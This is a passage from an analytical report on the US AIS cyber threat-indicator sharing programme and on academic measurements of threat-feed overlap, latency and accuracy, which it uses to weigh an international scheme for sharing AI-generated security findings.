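| Year | Items shared | Federal participants | Other participants | All participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1,732,389 | 33 | 155 | 188 |
| 2018 | 4,407,831 | 33 | 219 | 252 |
| 2019 | 4,584,463 | 45 | 223 | 268 |
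| 2020 | 12,041,366 | 52 | 252 | 304 |
| 2021 | 9,888,099 | 21 | 129 | 150 |
| 2022 | 809,844 | 18 | 117 | 135 |
| 2023 | 1,052,596 | 17 | 71 | 88 |
| 2024 | 10,281,582 | 18 | 87 | 105 |

The 2022 collapse happened because one federal agency, which the auditors do not name, stopped supplying about 9 million items. It cited unspecified security concerns about transferring information from its own system to AIS. The collection reserved for federal agencies fell from 9,484,158 items in 2021 to 413,834 in 2022, according to figures FedScoop took from the 2024 audit. That is a 96% drop, although in 2025 DHS OIG put it at 99%. The rest of AIS hardly changed. Subtracting the federal collection from the yearly totals leaves about 404,000 items in 2021 and 396,000 in 2022.

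The recovery in 2024 also came from a single supplier. A company that runs a cybersecurity platform joined in March and began passing on indicators from its customers' data. It added more than 4 million items to each of the two main collections, making up 89% of the public collection and 83% of the federal one.

The participant count fell by half in 2021, while the number of items fell by only 18%. The auditors blamed the decline in participation partly on CISA's lack of a strategy for recruiting and keeping contributors. That may have contributed, but CISA's pause in outreach can't be the main cause, because most of the drop came before the pause began in May 2022.

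The participant count also understates how many organisations see the data. Some industry groups and commercial security products pass the AIS feed on to their members and customers, and some federal agencies get it through a shared service. A small organisation that dropped its direct connection could still receive the same indicators from its security vendor.

DHS OIG warned in 2025 that CISA relied too heavily on a few contributors. An output-only agreement would have this weakness from the start because it would have few producers. AIS is voluntary, so nobody could oblige the federal agency to continue sharing or to give notice. An agreement could require producers to give notice before stopping and to cover for each other. It would be harder to write a clause for a producer that stops because it no longer trusts the channel.

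### Counting the same item twice

The totals are less exact than they look. AIS has three collections: a public one for all participants, a federal one, and a small one for organisations that sign a closer cooperation agreement with CISA. The total for 2024 is simply their sum:

```
public         4,955,678
federal        5,319,753
cooperation        6,151
              ----------
total         10,281,582
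```

An item that CISA puts in both the public and the federal collection therefore counts twice. The main contributor accounts for about 4.41 million items in the public collection (89%) and about 4.42 million in the federal one (83%). These totals are so close that they probably count the same items. If so, AIS carried at most about 5.9 million distinct items in 2024, and fewer if the other contributors' items overlap too.

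The later series also counts some items twice in its totals for 2017 and 2018. In 2020 the auditors reported that CISA had shared 332,389 items with private recipients in 2017 and about 1.4 million with federal ones. The later series gives the 2017 total as 1,732,389, which is the exact figure added to the rounded one. But the auditors had noted in 2020 that the federal feed already included everything in the private feed.

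For 2019 and 2020, the series switches to the number of items CISA received, which was almost the same as the number it shared in those years. In 2018, however, CISA received 12.2 million items, including duplicates and items it dropped, and shared about 4 million. Comparing the 12.2 million with the 12.0 million for 2020 would suggest that AIS had not grown. The growth before 2021 is therefore doubtful, but the swings of 2022 and 2024 have known causes and are too large for such errors to explain.

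Removing the largest contributor gives a better idea of what everybody else supplied:

| Collection | 2023 | 2024 | 2024 without the largest contributor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 513,915 | 4,955,678 | about 545,000 |
| Federal | 524,899 | 5,319,753 | about 904,000 |
| Cooperation | 13,782 | 6,151 | 6,151 |
| Sum | 1,052,596 | 10,281,582 | about 1,456,000 |

Without that company, the total would have risen by about 38% instead of almost tenfold. The public collection, which was open to every participant, would barely have grown.

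The tenfold rise was in what CISA made available, and some recipients took in little of it. The figures come from the *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), which the intelligence community's inspector general (IC OIG) compiled from reviews at seven parts of the government. The Department of Energy received 180,790 items through AIS in 2023 and 274,972 in 2024. The Department of Justice received 184,310 in 2023 and 123,172 in 2024. In 2023 each department received about a third as many items as the federal collection held. In 2024 Energy received about 5% as many and Justice about 2%.

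The inspectors general do not explain the difference. The departments may have filtered out the new contributor's items, or they may count differently from CISA. Either way, a tenfold increase in supply had no visible effect on how much these two departments loaded. A producer of AI findings could likewise report a similar increase in the findings it sent to a state, even if the state's networks were using no more of them than before.

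### What a dollar per indicator buys

CISA officials put the running cost of AIS at an average of $1 million a month. Over a year, that gives very different costs per item depending on what one counts:

| What to count in 2024 | Items | Cost per item |
|---|---|---|
| All three collections added together | 10.28 million | $1.17 |
| The federal collection alone | 5.32 million | $2.26 |
| All three without the largest contributor | 1.46 million | $8.24 |

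If the monthly cost had been the same in 2023, each item would have cost $11.40. By this measure, AIS appears to have become about ten times more efficient when one company joined. It looks less efficient when measured by the cost per direct participant, about $114,000 in 2024, but that figure leaves out everyone who gets the data indirectly.

None of these figures measures protection. One indicator that stops an attack on a hospital is worth more than a million that never match anything, or that match only after the attackers have left. CISA could halve its cost per item by importing several million old addresses, but its users would be worse off because they would have more to sort. The number of participants is a poor measure too, because an agency that connects to AIS but never loads the feed counts as much as one that uses it to block attacks every day.

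After nine years and five reviews, there was still no figure for how many attacks AIS had helped to stop. To measure protection, AIS would need to record how often a shared item matched something on a recipient's network, whether the match was real, and whether it came in time to prevent harm. It doesn't collect this information. CISA officials told the auditors in 2025 that the agency's sharing systems are "not designed for, or meant to, capture the usefulness or usage" of indicators.

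An AI agreement could avoid this if the parties decided at the start what recipients must report. Recipients might resist, because a list of confirmed matches shows which of their networks attackers have reached. They could instead report only totals, such as the number of confirmed matches per month, which would reveal less.

### Indicators without an explanation

The auditors' main complaint about quality is that AIS indicators lack context. In 2020, 11 of the 17 participants who answered said so, including six of the seven companies. Six of the 17 bought or gathered extra information to make the indicators usable. In 2022, the organisations the auditors interviewed also said that most indicators lacked enough context to make a decision.

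The audits are somewhat unclear about what was missing. DHS OIG's 2020 and 2022 reports list IP addresses, domain names and file hashes as examples of contextual information, but these are the indicators themselves. The intelligence community's inspector general, whose earlier findings the 2022 report cites, described the problem more clearly: much of the information received did not explain why an indicator was bad or whether it was still relevant.

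The other complaint in 2022 was about false positives. Some items in the public feed were addresses or files already known to be harmless, and CISA responded by improving its list of known good items to keep out of AIS. Federal officials said that some agencies had shared unconfirmed malware indicators, which set off false alarms in other agencies' tools. Some recipients could filter out such items, but others lacked both the expertise and the software. The auditors did not report how common false positives were.

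In March 2022, CISA released a new version of AIS that added more fields for context and an "opinion score", which indicates whether other sources available to CISA corroborate an item. A recipient can set a threshold and load only the items that score above it. This helps a small team that cannot check items itself if the score is reliable, which none of the audits tested.

A score based on corroboration would also work badly for AI findings. An advanced system is most useful when it finds something nobody else has seen, but then no other source can confirm it. Under CISA's method, the newest findings would tend to score low, and cautious recipients would filter them out. Producers would need other evidence, such as a record of how often their earlier findings had proved correct.

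The complaints continued after the upgrade. In the joint report for 2023 and 2024, the Department of Commerce said that many AIS items lacked context or enough information to tell if they were still relevant, and it was using another company's software to add what was missing. A unit of the Treasury that runs security operations had decided not to take AIS directly. It got CISA's indicators through a commercial aggregator and loaded them only from sources with a good record. (Commercial feeds have quality problems of their own.)

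CISA deliberately withholds some of the missing context. It draws some indicators from classified sources and removes the sensitive parts before release, so the explanation can stay secret after the indicator becomes public. The Treasury reported that declassified information often came with no context. CISA also used to send fully classified indicators to a small number of companies with security clearances. It sent 13,163 of them in 2020 and 2,315 in 2023, then stopped in 2024 after concluding that any presumed successes didn't justify the technology and staff costs.

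A producer that wanted to hide how its AI system finds attacks would also have to either remove the explanation or restrict the finding to a few recipients. An AI system can write a new explanation from unclassified facts in seconds, a task CISA's analysts do by hand. Someone would still have to check that the explanation didn't reveal anything secret.

### Sorting matters more than volume

In all of these audits, some recipients struggled with the number of items they received. Smaller agencies told the auditors in 2020 that they lacked the staff to sift through the items. In the 2025 joint report, the Department of Energy mentioned "information-sharing fatigue" among its industry partners.

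CISA officials told DHS OIG in 2025 that participants reported less trouble with the volume of data than with picking out the items that concern their own sector. A power company's detection tools may have room for only a limited number of rules, so the company wants rules for the threats most likely to affect power companies. It can't choose them if nobody has labelled the items by sector, and some participants avoid unlabelled data altogether. AIS has no collections for individual sectors.

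This evidence is second-hand, and the agency it comes from has an interest in the answer because it has been increasing the volume. But it agrees with what happened at Energy and Justice in 2024, when ten times as much became available and they took in roughly the same amount as before. It also suggests a job that AI could do well. A language model could label millions of items by sector, software and country at little cost. However, the labels would be only as good as the evidence behind them, and an address that hasn't yet been used in an attack has no targets from which to identify a sector.

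Software problems also keep agencies from using some indicators. Security vendors support the latest versions of STIX and TAXII unevenly, so an agency can receive an indicator that it can't load into its firewall. Threat intelligence platforms, which store and sort indicators before passing them to other tools, handle the formats better, but CISA saw few federal agencies adopting them. Contributing indicators is even harder than using them. Smaller agencies could write up an attack and email the report to others, but they couldn't convert it into the format that AIS requires.

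These are federal agencies in one of the richest countries, with a White House instruction to take part and a government office to help them connect. A poorer state would probably find it harder, although building its systems from scratch around the format the producer uses would give it one advantage.

### Prompt by one clock, late by another

The inspectors general concluded in the joint report that agencies generally shared and received information in a timely way, meaning that it was available in real time or as quickly as operations allowed. This standard mainly tests how fast an agency passes an item on. It leaves out the time before anyone discovers the threat, which was longer than all the later steps combined in the invented hospital example.

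The Treasury's security operations unit reported that information from CISA arrived several weeks or months after the attackers had been active. That is far too late for phishing links that expire within days, though the unit could still use the information to search old logs for past intrusions. The unit used an aggregator, which may have caused part of the delay. Another Treasury office, which deals with banks and other financial firms, said the information it received arrived on time.

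Defence agencies also had mixed experiences. Some waited weeks for other agencies to send enough information to act on. The Defense Intelligence Agency could not act on one report in May 2023 because the report was inaccurate. After an update to AIS, a firewall blocked some sensitive data and delayed sharing. The joint report gives no distribution of delays, so it does not show whether the Treasury unit's experience was typical or unusually bad.

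### The case for AIS

Some participants like the programme. In 2020, 5 of the 17 who answered called it effective or helpful, and others found it beneficial even though they thought the indicators were not very accurate. The ten private participants whom the auditors heard from in 2025 said AIS was useful and effective in protecting their systems. But the auditors had approached 110 private and other non-federal organisations, and those that replied may well be the most enthusiastic users. Responses from organisations that left AIS after 2020 would have been more informative.

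After attackers hid malware in updates to SolarWinds' network management software, agencies shared indicators and malware samples from the attack. CISA and a military cyber unit used them to analyse variants of the malware and trace their origins. DHS OIG presented this in 2022 as a benefit of sharing. The indicators helped skilled analysts investigate a major attack, which is a different use from helping a small recipient block one automatically.

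CISA accepted the recommendations in each audit, but its answers didn't always satisfy the auditors. In 2022, when they asked for a way to verify the number of indicators, CISA pointed to its new opinion score, which is unrelated to the count. After the 2024 audit, it told The Record that it was committed to strengthening information sharing and was looking at alternatives to AIS.

Official reviews of compliance are more favourable. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found in 2023 that all seven agencies responsible under CISA 2015 had developed the policies and procedures the law requires. The joint report found much the same for 2023 and 2024, and no agency knew of any harm to privacy. These findings matter for an international agreement because they show that many organisations can exchange attack data for years without an obvious scandal over personal information. They don't contradict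 the complaints about quality, since an agency can follow every procedure and still send indicators that nobody uses.

### A law that keeps expiring

CISA 2015 protects companies from legal liability when they share threat information under its procedures. In return, they must remove personal details that have no direct connection to the threat. The Department of Justice reported that some companies still fear antitrust claims, or think that cooperating with law enforcement will draw scrutiny from regulators.

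Congress gave the law a ten-year term, which ended on 30 September 2025, and the law lapsed during a government shutdown (The IT Nerd, 2026, *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December*). Congress revived it on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026, and it briefly lapsed again around that date. *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) reports both lapses. The current extension, part of a stopgap funding bill, runs to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

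The White House has called for a lasting renewal of the law, and a coalition of 35 industry groups has pressed Congress to extend its liability protections, according to DiMolfetta's *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections* (2026). The groups want a ten-year renewal in the annual defence bill, Starks writes in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (2026). Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, is holding up a long-term renewal by insisting that it include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

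Industry groups and federal officials warn that a lapse in the law discourages companies from sharing. This is plausible, and CISA also expected the number of indicators to fall if the law expired. But the industry groups want the law's protection for themselves, and the audits only run to the end of 2024, before either lapse. Comparing AIS traffic in September, October and December 2025 would show how much the law matters, if the largest contributor's items were counted separately.

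A state that depended on AI findings from American companies would be exposed to disputes like this one. Its supply of findings could weaken because two groups of US senators disagreed about an unrelated issue on which the state had no vote. A treaty could commit the US government to keep sharing, but the companies would still want protection under domestic law before handing over data from their customers' networks.

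The future of AIS has been uncertain for some time. In 2024 CISA told the auditors that it would finish evaluating the service by 31 July 2025. In September 2025 it promised an evaluation of costs and benefits by 30 June 2026, and said it had no near-term plans to close AIS even if the law expired. It intended to merge AIS into a broader platform, Threat Intelligence Enterprise Services, which would also carry commercial feeds and data from other government systems. CISA had begun work on that strategy a year earlier, but could show the auditors only an outline that its leadership had not yet approved.

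## What measurements of threat feeds show

The audits of AIS did not establish how many attacks its indicators had stopped. Academic researchers have answered narrower questions by downloading feeds and measuring how much they agree, how soon each one lists a threat, and how well they match outside records of attacks. Nearly all of this work concerns IP addresses, domains and file hashes, so it is less relevant to detection rules and barely relevant to vulnerability reports.

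### How to compare two feeds

Suppose that ten internet addresses attack other networks in the same week, and that two invented feeds list some of them:

| Address | Attacks begin | Feed A lists it | Feed B lists it |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Day 0 | Day 2 | Day 5 |
| b | Day 0 | Day 4 | Day 1 |
| c | Day 1 | Day 3 | Never |
| d | Day 1 | Day 2 | Never |
| e | Day 2 | Never | Day 3 |
| f | Day 2 | Never | Day 6 |
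| g, h, i and j | Day 3 | Never | Never |
| A popular website | No attack | Never | Day 4 |

Li, Dunn and colleagues (2019), in *Reading the Tea Leaves*, defined a set of metrics that later studies have largely kept. For the two invented feeds, they give these results:

| Metric | Meaning | Feed A | Feed B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | Number of indicators | 4 | 5 |
| Overlap | Share of the feed's indicators that the other feed also has | 2/4 = 50% | 2/5 = 40% |
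| Exclusive contribution | Share that no other feed has | 50% | 60% |
| Relative latency | Average delay behind the first feed to list an address, for shared addresses | (0 + 3)/2 = 1.5 days | (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5 days |
| Absolute latency | Average delay after the attacks begin | 2.25 days | 2.75 days |
| Accuracy (precision) | Share of the feed's indicators that belong there | 4/4 = 100% | 4/5 = 80% |
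| Coverage | Share of all attacking addresses that the feed lists | 4/10 = 40% | 4/10 = 40% |

The percentage of overlap depends on the denominator. The two shared addresses are 50% of feed A, 40% of feed B and 29% of the seven addresses on the combined list. Studies use different denominators, so their percentages aren't always comparable.

The last three metrics require the data in the "Attacks begin" column, which nobody has for the real internet. A researcher with only the two feeds would conclude that they were equally fast and shared about half their contents, without knowing that both had missed four attackers or that one entry was a mistake. Li and colleagues knew of no way to establish the truth at any reasonable scale. Researchers therefore measure overlap and relative latency directly, and estimate the rest from partial substitutes for a full list of attacks.

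### Most indicators appear in only one feed

Li and colleagues collected 47 feeds of IP addresses and 8 of file hashes every hour from December 2017 to July 2018. The feeds included public lists, an exchange run by Facebook and some cheaper commercial services. Among addresses that scan the internet for openings, 73% appeared in only one feed. The share was 88% for addresses that guess passwords, and over 97% in each of the other four categories: malware servers, botnets, exploits and spam. The hash feeds also had almost no overlap.

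Large feeds missed some of the indicators in small ones. The scanning feeds ranged from 1,572 addresses to more than 400,000, yet about a third of the smallest feed's addresses appeared in none of the others. Li and colleagues ran the same analysis on data from 2016 and again found that feeds shared less than a tenth of their indicators.

*FeedMeter* (Rüedlinger, Klauser and colleagues, 2024) followed more than 150 open sources from March 2018 to April 2022. In two six-month samples, a year apart, 77% and 78% of entries appeared in only one feed. The true share is probably a little higher, because the study counted related lists from the same provider as separate feeds.

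Free lists might disagree because volunteers compile them from whatever they happen to see. In *A different cup of TI?*, Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues (2020) tested whether paid feeds avoid this problem. One of them took an internship at an organisation that subscribed to two leading vendors. Such services cost roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. The data contained 420,173 indicators from 2013 to 2018.

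For the 22 attackers that both vendors claimed to track, the average overlap between their data was 2.8% for IP addresses, 4.0% for domains and 2.5% for file hashes. The highest overlap for any attacker was 21%, for one group's IP addresses. The vendors' data also had almost nothing in common with free sources. Four large open feeds listed 187,996 addresses in October 2018. Over a surrounding period of five months, 3 of those addresses appeared in one vendor's data and 10 in the other's.

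These figures come from one customer's subscription, which included only some of each vendor's topics. Bouwman and colleagues also compared only the indicators that came with written reports. They left out one vendor's separate bulk feed because the other vendor had no equivalent. That feed may have contained indicators missing from the vendor's reports, so the vendor may have known more than the comparison suggests.

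*Looking under the Streetlights* (Egbers 2021), a master's thesis from the same Dutch university, extended the comparison to five paid vendors. None had more than 7% of its indicators in common with the others, so the first result is less likely to have been peculiar to two companies. But no later study appears to have repeated the comparison of leading paid services, so the best evidence on the most expensive feeds is more than five years old.

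*TIBlender* (2026) provides newer measurements for open sources, using a system that gathers indicators from social media posts in many languages. Each of six public feeds lacked between 83.0% and 99.6% of the indicators the system found over 31 days. This low overlap is consistent with the earlier studies, but the paper compares one new source with existing feeds and does not update those studies' results for each feed.

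### Why feeds disagree

Low overlap can mean that each feed covers little. If two feeds drew at random from the same set of threats, the share of feed A's indicators that also appeared in feed B would estimate feed B's coverage. In the invented example, this estimate is 50%, while feed B's true coverage is 40%. In a sample of the real vendors' data from late 2018, 13% of the first vendor's indicators appeared in the second's data and 1.3% of the second's appeared in the first's, so the same method would put coverage at 13% for the second vendor and 1.3% for the first.

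But vendors don't draw at random. A vendor with many European banks as customers will see attacks on those banks, while one that protects American defence firms will see different attacks. Each could cover its own customers' threats very well and still have few indicators in common with the other. The random-draw estimate would then be far too low. Li and colleagues think both explanations apply: there are very many malicious addresses and files, and each collection method picks up a different part of them.

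Errors also reduce overlap, because two producers seldom make the same mistake. The rules for matching reduce it too. Li and colleagues treated an address as valid for 30 days if its feed gave no end date, while Bouwman and colleagues allowed 360 days to find as much overlap as possible. If one feed lists a block of addresses and another lists a single address inside it, a simple comparison counts no match.

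A recipient should combine feeds that differ because they have different vantage points, since each adds threats the others can't see, but it should not combine feeds that differ because they are full of errors, since the errors would add up too. The recipient can't tell from the overlap figure alone which case it faces.

Vendors also keep findings to themselves. Galloway, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem*, avoided the problem of missing ground truth by making their own indicators. They sent out harmless but suspicious-looking files containing marked network addresses, then watched where the marks turned up. According to SC Media, about 20 of 30 security vendors (67%) analysed the files, but only about 5 (17%) shared what they found.

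In the same experiment, once a vendor passed an indicator on, someone almost always acted to disrupt the apparent threat. This is the most encouraging result for sharing in any of these studies. It suggests that the problem was too little sharing, at least among security companies, which have the staff and tools to use what they receive. A ministry with two analysts might respond less reliably.

### How late the indicators arrive

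Bouwman and colleagues found that when the two paid vendors shared an indicator, it appeared in the second vendor's data more than a month after the first's, on average. The evidence is limited to 44 indicators, of which one vendor had 16 first and the other had 28 first. The five-month sample from 2018 also contained 44 shared indicators, so the delay probably describes those months, although the study attributes it to all six years.

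The average also leaves out every indicator that never reached the second vendor, which is nearly all of them. A customer of the slower vendor would get a few indicators after a month and never get the rest. But the dates are those of the vendors' reports, and a vendor may have started blocking an address for its customers before it finished its report.

Open feeds vary widely in how quickly they list scanning addresses. Li and colleagues estimated this delay with a network telescope, a large block of unused internet addresses that records whatever traffic arrives. Nobody has a reason to contact unused addresses, so most of that traffic comes from scanners or misconfigured machines. The typical feed listed a scanner one to three days after the telescope first detected it, and the slowest took almost nine days. Larger feeds were not consistently faster than smaller ones.

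Griffioen, Booij and Doerr (2020), in *Quality Evaluation of Cyber Threat Intelligence Feeds*, found much longer delays. They studied 17 open feeds over 14 months and another 7 over 7 months. Most indicators had been active for at least 20 days before a feed listed them. The two results are compatible because a scanner contacts millions of machines and is detected quickly, whereas a server that controls malware may communicate only with its victims. Twenty days is four times the lifetime that MISP's developers chose for phishing links.

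For phishing domains, *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) measured how far other blocklists lagged behind that of the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry body:

| Blocklist | Median delay behind APWG | Average delay behind APWG |
|---|---|---|
| OpenPhish | 4.1 days | 257.9 days |
| PhishTank | 4.4 days | 167.7 days |
| Phishunt.io | 930.8 days | 676.1 days |

The first two lists picked up half of the shared domains within about four days, but some domains took so long that the average delay was many months. An average would therefore be a poor way to specify delay in an agreement. It would be better to promise that, say, 90% of indicators would arrive within a day. The comparison starts from APWG's own detections, so it doesn't cover phishing domains that APWG missed.

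Social media can be faster than a feed, but usually isn't. Of the 1,126 indicators found in both *TIBlender*'s results and the public feeds, only 18.7% appeared in *TIBlender*'s results first.

Many lists also keep entries long after they have stopped being useful. In about half of the feeds that Rüedlinger and colleagues analysed, more than 75% of entries were over 60 days old. Only nine feeds had a majority of entries from the past day. Old entries can still be useful because attackers reuse servers. Three malware feeds in the study by Li and colleagues still listed over 40% of the addresses they had carried two years earlier, and the recipient has to work out whether those servers are still dangerous or the feed's owner has forgotten to remove them.

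A feed can consist mostly of old entries and still add new ones promptly. Rüedlinger and colleagues had access to a commercial feed of domains for about six months in 2019. Three-quarters of its entries were more than 60 days old, but 37% of the spam domains and 30% of the phishing domains it added had entered the domain name system at most three days earlier. A recipient could get most of the benefit by loading only the additions and applying its own expiry dates.

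Rüedlinger and colleagues also checked lists of domains that malware such as Flubot generates by algorithm. The share of domains that attackers or others had registered varied widely by malware. On one list, it was 86% of the domains added in one three-month sample and 48% in a later one. For Conficker, an old computer worm, it was about 1% in both samples, so early warnings from that list would consist almost entirely of domains nobody had registered.

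### Harmless addresses on the lists

It is easier to prove that some entries are wrong than that the rest are right. Li and colleagues looked for addresses that plainly shouldn't be on a blocklist. Of their 47 IP feeds, 33 contained at least one address that had been unreachable over the internet for the preceding week. In 13 feeds, such addresses made up more than 1% of the entries. They made up 79% of one spam feed, but its maintainers probably included them on purpose, since some spam lists cover address ranges that criminals own but aren't currently using.

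Other errors would have caused immediate trouble for anyone who blocked every listed address. Twenty-one feeds included addresses belonging to very popular websites, such as GitHub, Dropbox and Bing. One paid malware feed had 3,489 addresses belonging to content delivery networks, which store and deliver web pages for many unrelated sites. These were only 1.6% of the addresses the feed added during the study, but blocking a single one could cut off many legitimate sites.

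Griffioen and colleagues found that a network that blocked the IP addresses on open lists could cause large amounts of collateral damage. Several customers may share one address, so even a correct entry can block innocent people. A precision figure that counts only wrong entries does not measure this harm.

These tests can only set an upper limit on a feed's accuracy. A list with no famous websites on it could still be half wrong. For file hashes, Li and colleagues used VirusTotal, which runs files past more than 70 antivirus products. Their results show that, of the 944,257 hashes in Facebook's feed, at least one product flagged 12% as malicious, no product flagged another 51%, and the remaining 37% were not in VirusTotal. (Their text gives 37% as the share detected, apparently by mistake.) These results can't show whether Facebook listed harmless files or caught malware aimed at its own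 users that antivirus companies had missed.

### Checks against records of attacks

To estimate coverage, researchers need a record of attacks that doesn't come from the feeds, and the telescope supplied one for scanning. From January to March 2018 it recorded 20.7 million scanning addresses, and all the scanning feeds together listed fewer than 2% of them. Coverage was around 10% even for scanners that contacted more than 10,000 of the telescope's addresses in a day.

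The scanners missing from feeds matter less than their number suggests, because many are home devices with some common infection, and a defender gains little from a list of 20 million of them. Feed providers may leave them out deliberately. But the comparison does show that a recipient can't assume an address is safe just because no feed lists it.

*BotScan* (2026) offers a more demanding test, because it concerns machines that matter more to defenders. The project probed the internet for live servers and other machines that control networks of infected household devices, and found 382. It then looked them up in three well-known sources:

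| Source | Flagged as malicious | Share of the 382 |
|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 300 | 79% |
| URLhaus | 267 | 70% |
| IBM X-Force | 80 | 21% |

The first figure uses a loose standard, since *BotScan* counted an address as flagged if even one of VirusTotal's vendors had marked it. Even so, coverage of botnet control servers was far higher than coverage of scanners. Many researchers hunt for these servers, and there are few of them. The 382 are only the machines that this method of probing could find, so coverage of better-hidden ones may be lower.

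Coverage of detection rules is harder to define. *Mining the YARA Ecosystem* (2026) measures the share of distinct public YARA rules, and of the collections that hold them, that address each malware family. The spread was uneven, which the paper attributes to real gaps in detection. This measure helps find neglected families, but it doesn't give the share of actual attacks that the rules would catch, since twenty rules for one family may all miss its latest version.

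Emeksiz, Khatiwala and colleagues (2026), in *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense*, started from the attacks themselves. They took 54 confirmed attacks on services such as power and healthcare between 2010 and 2024, along with 12 comparison cases, mostly serious software flaws with no reported attack in the following 180 days. They then checked ten kinds of public source for anything connected to each case:

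| Source | Attacks with a related signal (of 54) | Comparison cases with a signal (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Research from leading security vendors | 42 | 4 |
| US government alerts | 15 | 0 |
| The US national vulnerability database | 11 | 11 |

Vendor research and one other source together covered 92.6% of the attacks. This is compatible with the findings of poor coverage, because Emeksiz and colleagues included an attack only if at least one public signal had appeared by the day it happened. Their figure therefore shows that warnings are concentrated in a few sources, but not how often an attack has a public warning.

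A "signal" could also be less specific than an indicator. A report on a criminal group, published three weeks before the group attacked a hospital, could count even if it contained nothing the hospital could have blocked. Coverage included signals that appeared after the attack. Vendor research signals that appeared on or before the day of the attack had a median lead of 24 days, which is enough time to install a missing update if the report made clear which one.

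The most useful part of the design is its comparison cases, 12 flaws that led to no known attack. The vulnerability database had entries for 11 of them, as expected of a catalogue of flaws. A recipient who treated every entry as a warning would be responding all year, including to flaws that led to no known attack. Twelve cases are too few to rank the better sources, though. US government alerts had no signal for any of the 12, but their true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 22%.

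### What paying customers value

Banks pay hundreds of thousands of dollars a year for these feeds despite their poor coverage. Bouwman and colleagues asked 14 professionals who used paid services, 11 in the Netherlands and 3 in Japan, what they got from them. All 14 valued context, 11 wanted indicators they could load into their tools without creating much noise, and only three mentioned price. Half mentioned coverage, but they meant reports about threats relevant to their own organisation, not a complete list of each attacker's addresses.

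Customers of threat feeds were limited mainly by their analysts' time. The head of security operations at an internet provider said that one commercial source had "negative value" because its alarms were mostly false and took so much time to investigate. Customers preferred a small, carefully chosen feed even though it would miss more attacks.

This preference is sensible because false alarms quickly swamp a small team. But customers also notice false alarms more than attacks the feed failed to list, which go unrecorded unless someone discovers them later. Only six of the 14 had set any criteria for judging a source. One bank tested four vendors by asking them about an attacker it had already observed. One vendor knew nothing, one was completely wrong and two were right. After a few more such tests, the bank kept the two that had been right.

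Customer satisfaction is a weak guide to protection. Egbers gathered 623 user ratings of individual threat reports from five vendors, and two-thirds were five stars out of five. He looked for links between the ratings and measurable features such as timeliness and overlap, but the few he found changed when he slightly altered the time period.

Eight of the 14 interviewees also valued being able to question the vendor's analysts, which a one-way feed does not allow. Contracts typically covered about ten questions a year, though vendors often answered more. One customer had half of an analyst's working time. A state that received AI findings with no right to ask about them would get less than an ordinary commercial subscriber.

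All 14 worked for organisations that could afford a paid service and had staff to use it. Their views are weak evidence of what a ministry without a security team would want. Poor coverage might matter more to such a ministry, because it would have no other sources.

### The same sensors behind a better model

Each producer sees attacks through its own sensors and its customers' networks. Rüedlinger and colleagues found feeds in which a single country accounted for a suspiciously high share of addresses. At the extreme, a typical snapshot of one feed contained only Dutch addresses in one sample and only Czech ones a year later. Griffioen and colleagues also found that many lists were skewed towards certain countries. These findings concern the locations of the malicious addresses, not the victims, but they suggest that collection is far from even.

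A customer in Japan told Bouwman and colleagues that the market was too centred on the United States and that some of the information was of no use to his organisation. Another customer warned that an American provider would never report on American spying. A state that received findings from only one or two producers would have no independent source to help it correct such a bias.

A more capable model would get more out of the evidence a producer already has. There is room for this. Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues (2026), in *A SoK for SoCs*, gave three language models the traces of real malware and replayed attacks, and the models recovered only a fraction of the indicators in them. Newer models would probably do better. But evidence that never reaches the producer sets a limit that no model can exceed, as an invented example shows. Suppose that a recipient state suffers 100 attacks in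 a year, of which 20 leave traces that a foreign producer can see:

| Case | Attacks the producer can see | Share it recognises | Attacks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| Much better model | 20 | 95% | 19 |
| Old model, with sensors in the recipient's networks | 60 | 50% | 30 |
| Better model and new sensors | 60 | 95% | 57 |

The better model finds nearly twice as many attacks as the old one, but the old model with better sensors finds even more. The gain from the better model is also three times as large when the better sensors are in place.

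A producer can fill some blind spots without local sensors. *BotScan* found control servers by probing from outside, and a producer can look for flaws in widely used software without seeing anyone's network. It may also recognize an attack on one country because the attack uses the same servers as an earlier one elsewhere. Without local sensors, a producer is most likely to miss attacks aimed at a single state. An email written for one ministry's staff, sent from a new domain and carrying new malware, may leave no trace outside that ministry, so the producer would need access to the ministry's mail logs to find it.

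## What recipients do with what they receive

Better models and sensors would improve what a producer sends, but the findings protect nobody until a recipient acts on them. Researchers have studied how recipients act much less than they have studied the feeds themselves. The main evidence comes from a volunteer community that published a blocklist, a large collection of public STIX data, a survey of MISP users and a panel of European experts.

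### Seven steps after delivery

| Step | What the recipient does | Staff and tools | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect | Receives the findings in a form its tools can read | An engineer; a TAXII client or MISP server | An agreement with the producer |
| Filter | Drops duplicates, stale items and known harmless addresses | An engineer to set the rules; a threat intelligence platform | Usually none |
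| Match | Searches its own traffic, files and logs | Stored logs and a detection tool | Access to logs that other bodies may own |
| Triage | Works out whether a match is a real attack | An analyst who knows the network | The right to examine the computer and question its user |
| Decide | Chooses to block, watch, repair or do nothing | A senior analyst or manager on duty | The power to accept the disruption |
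| Change a system | Blocks an address, disconnects a computer or installs a fix | Administrators; a firewall, resolver or update tool | The owner's consent, or a legal power to overrule it |
| Report back | Tells the producer whether the finding was right | An analyst, or a tool that sends sightings | Permission to disclose what happened |

A national CSIRT seldom owns the networks it protects, so it may have no power to disconnect an infected server.

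Recipients can skip steps with some findings. If a recipient trusts the producer enough to forgo triage, its DNS resolver can load a list of malicious domains and block them without anyone reading a log. A recipient of a vulnerability report searches a list of its software instead of its logs, and many public bodies have no such list.

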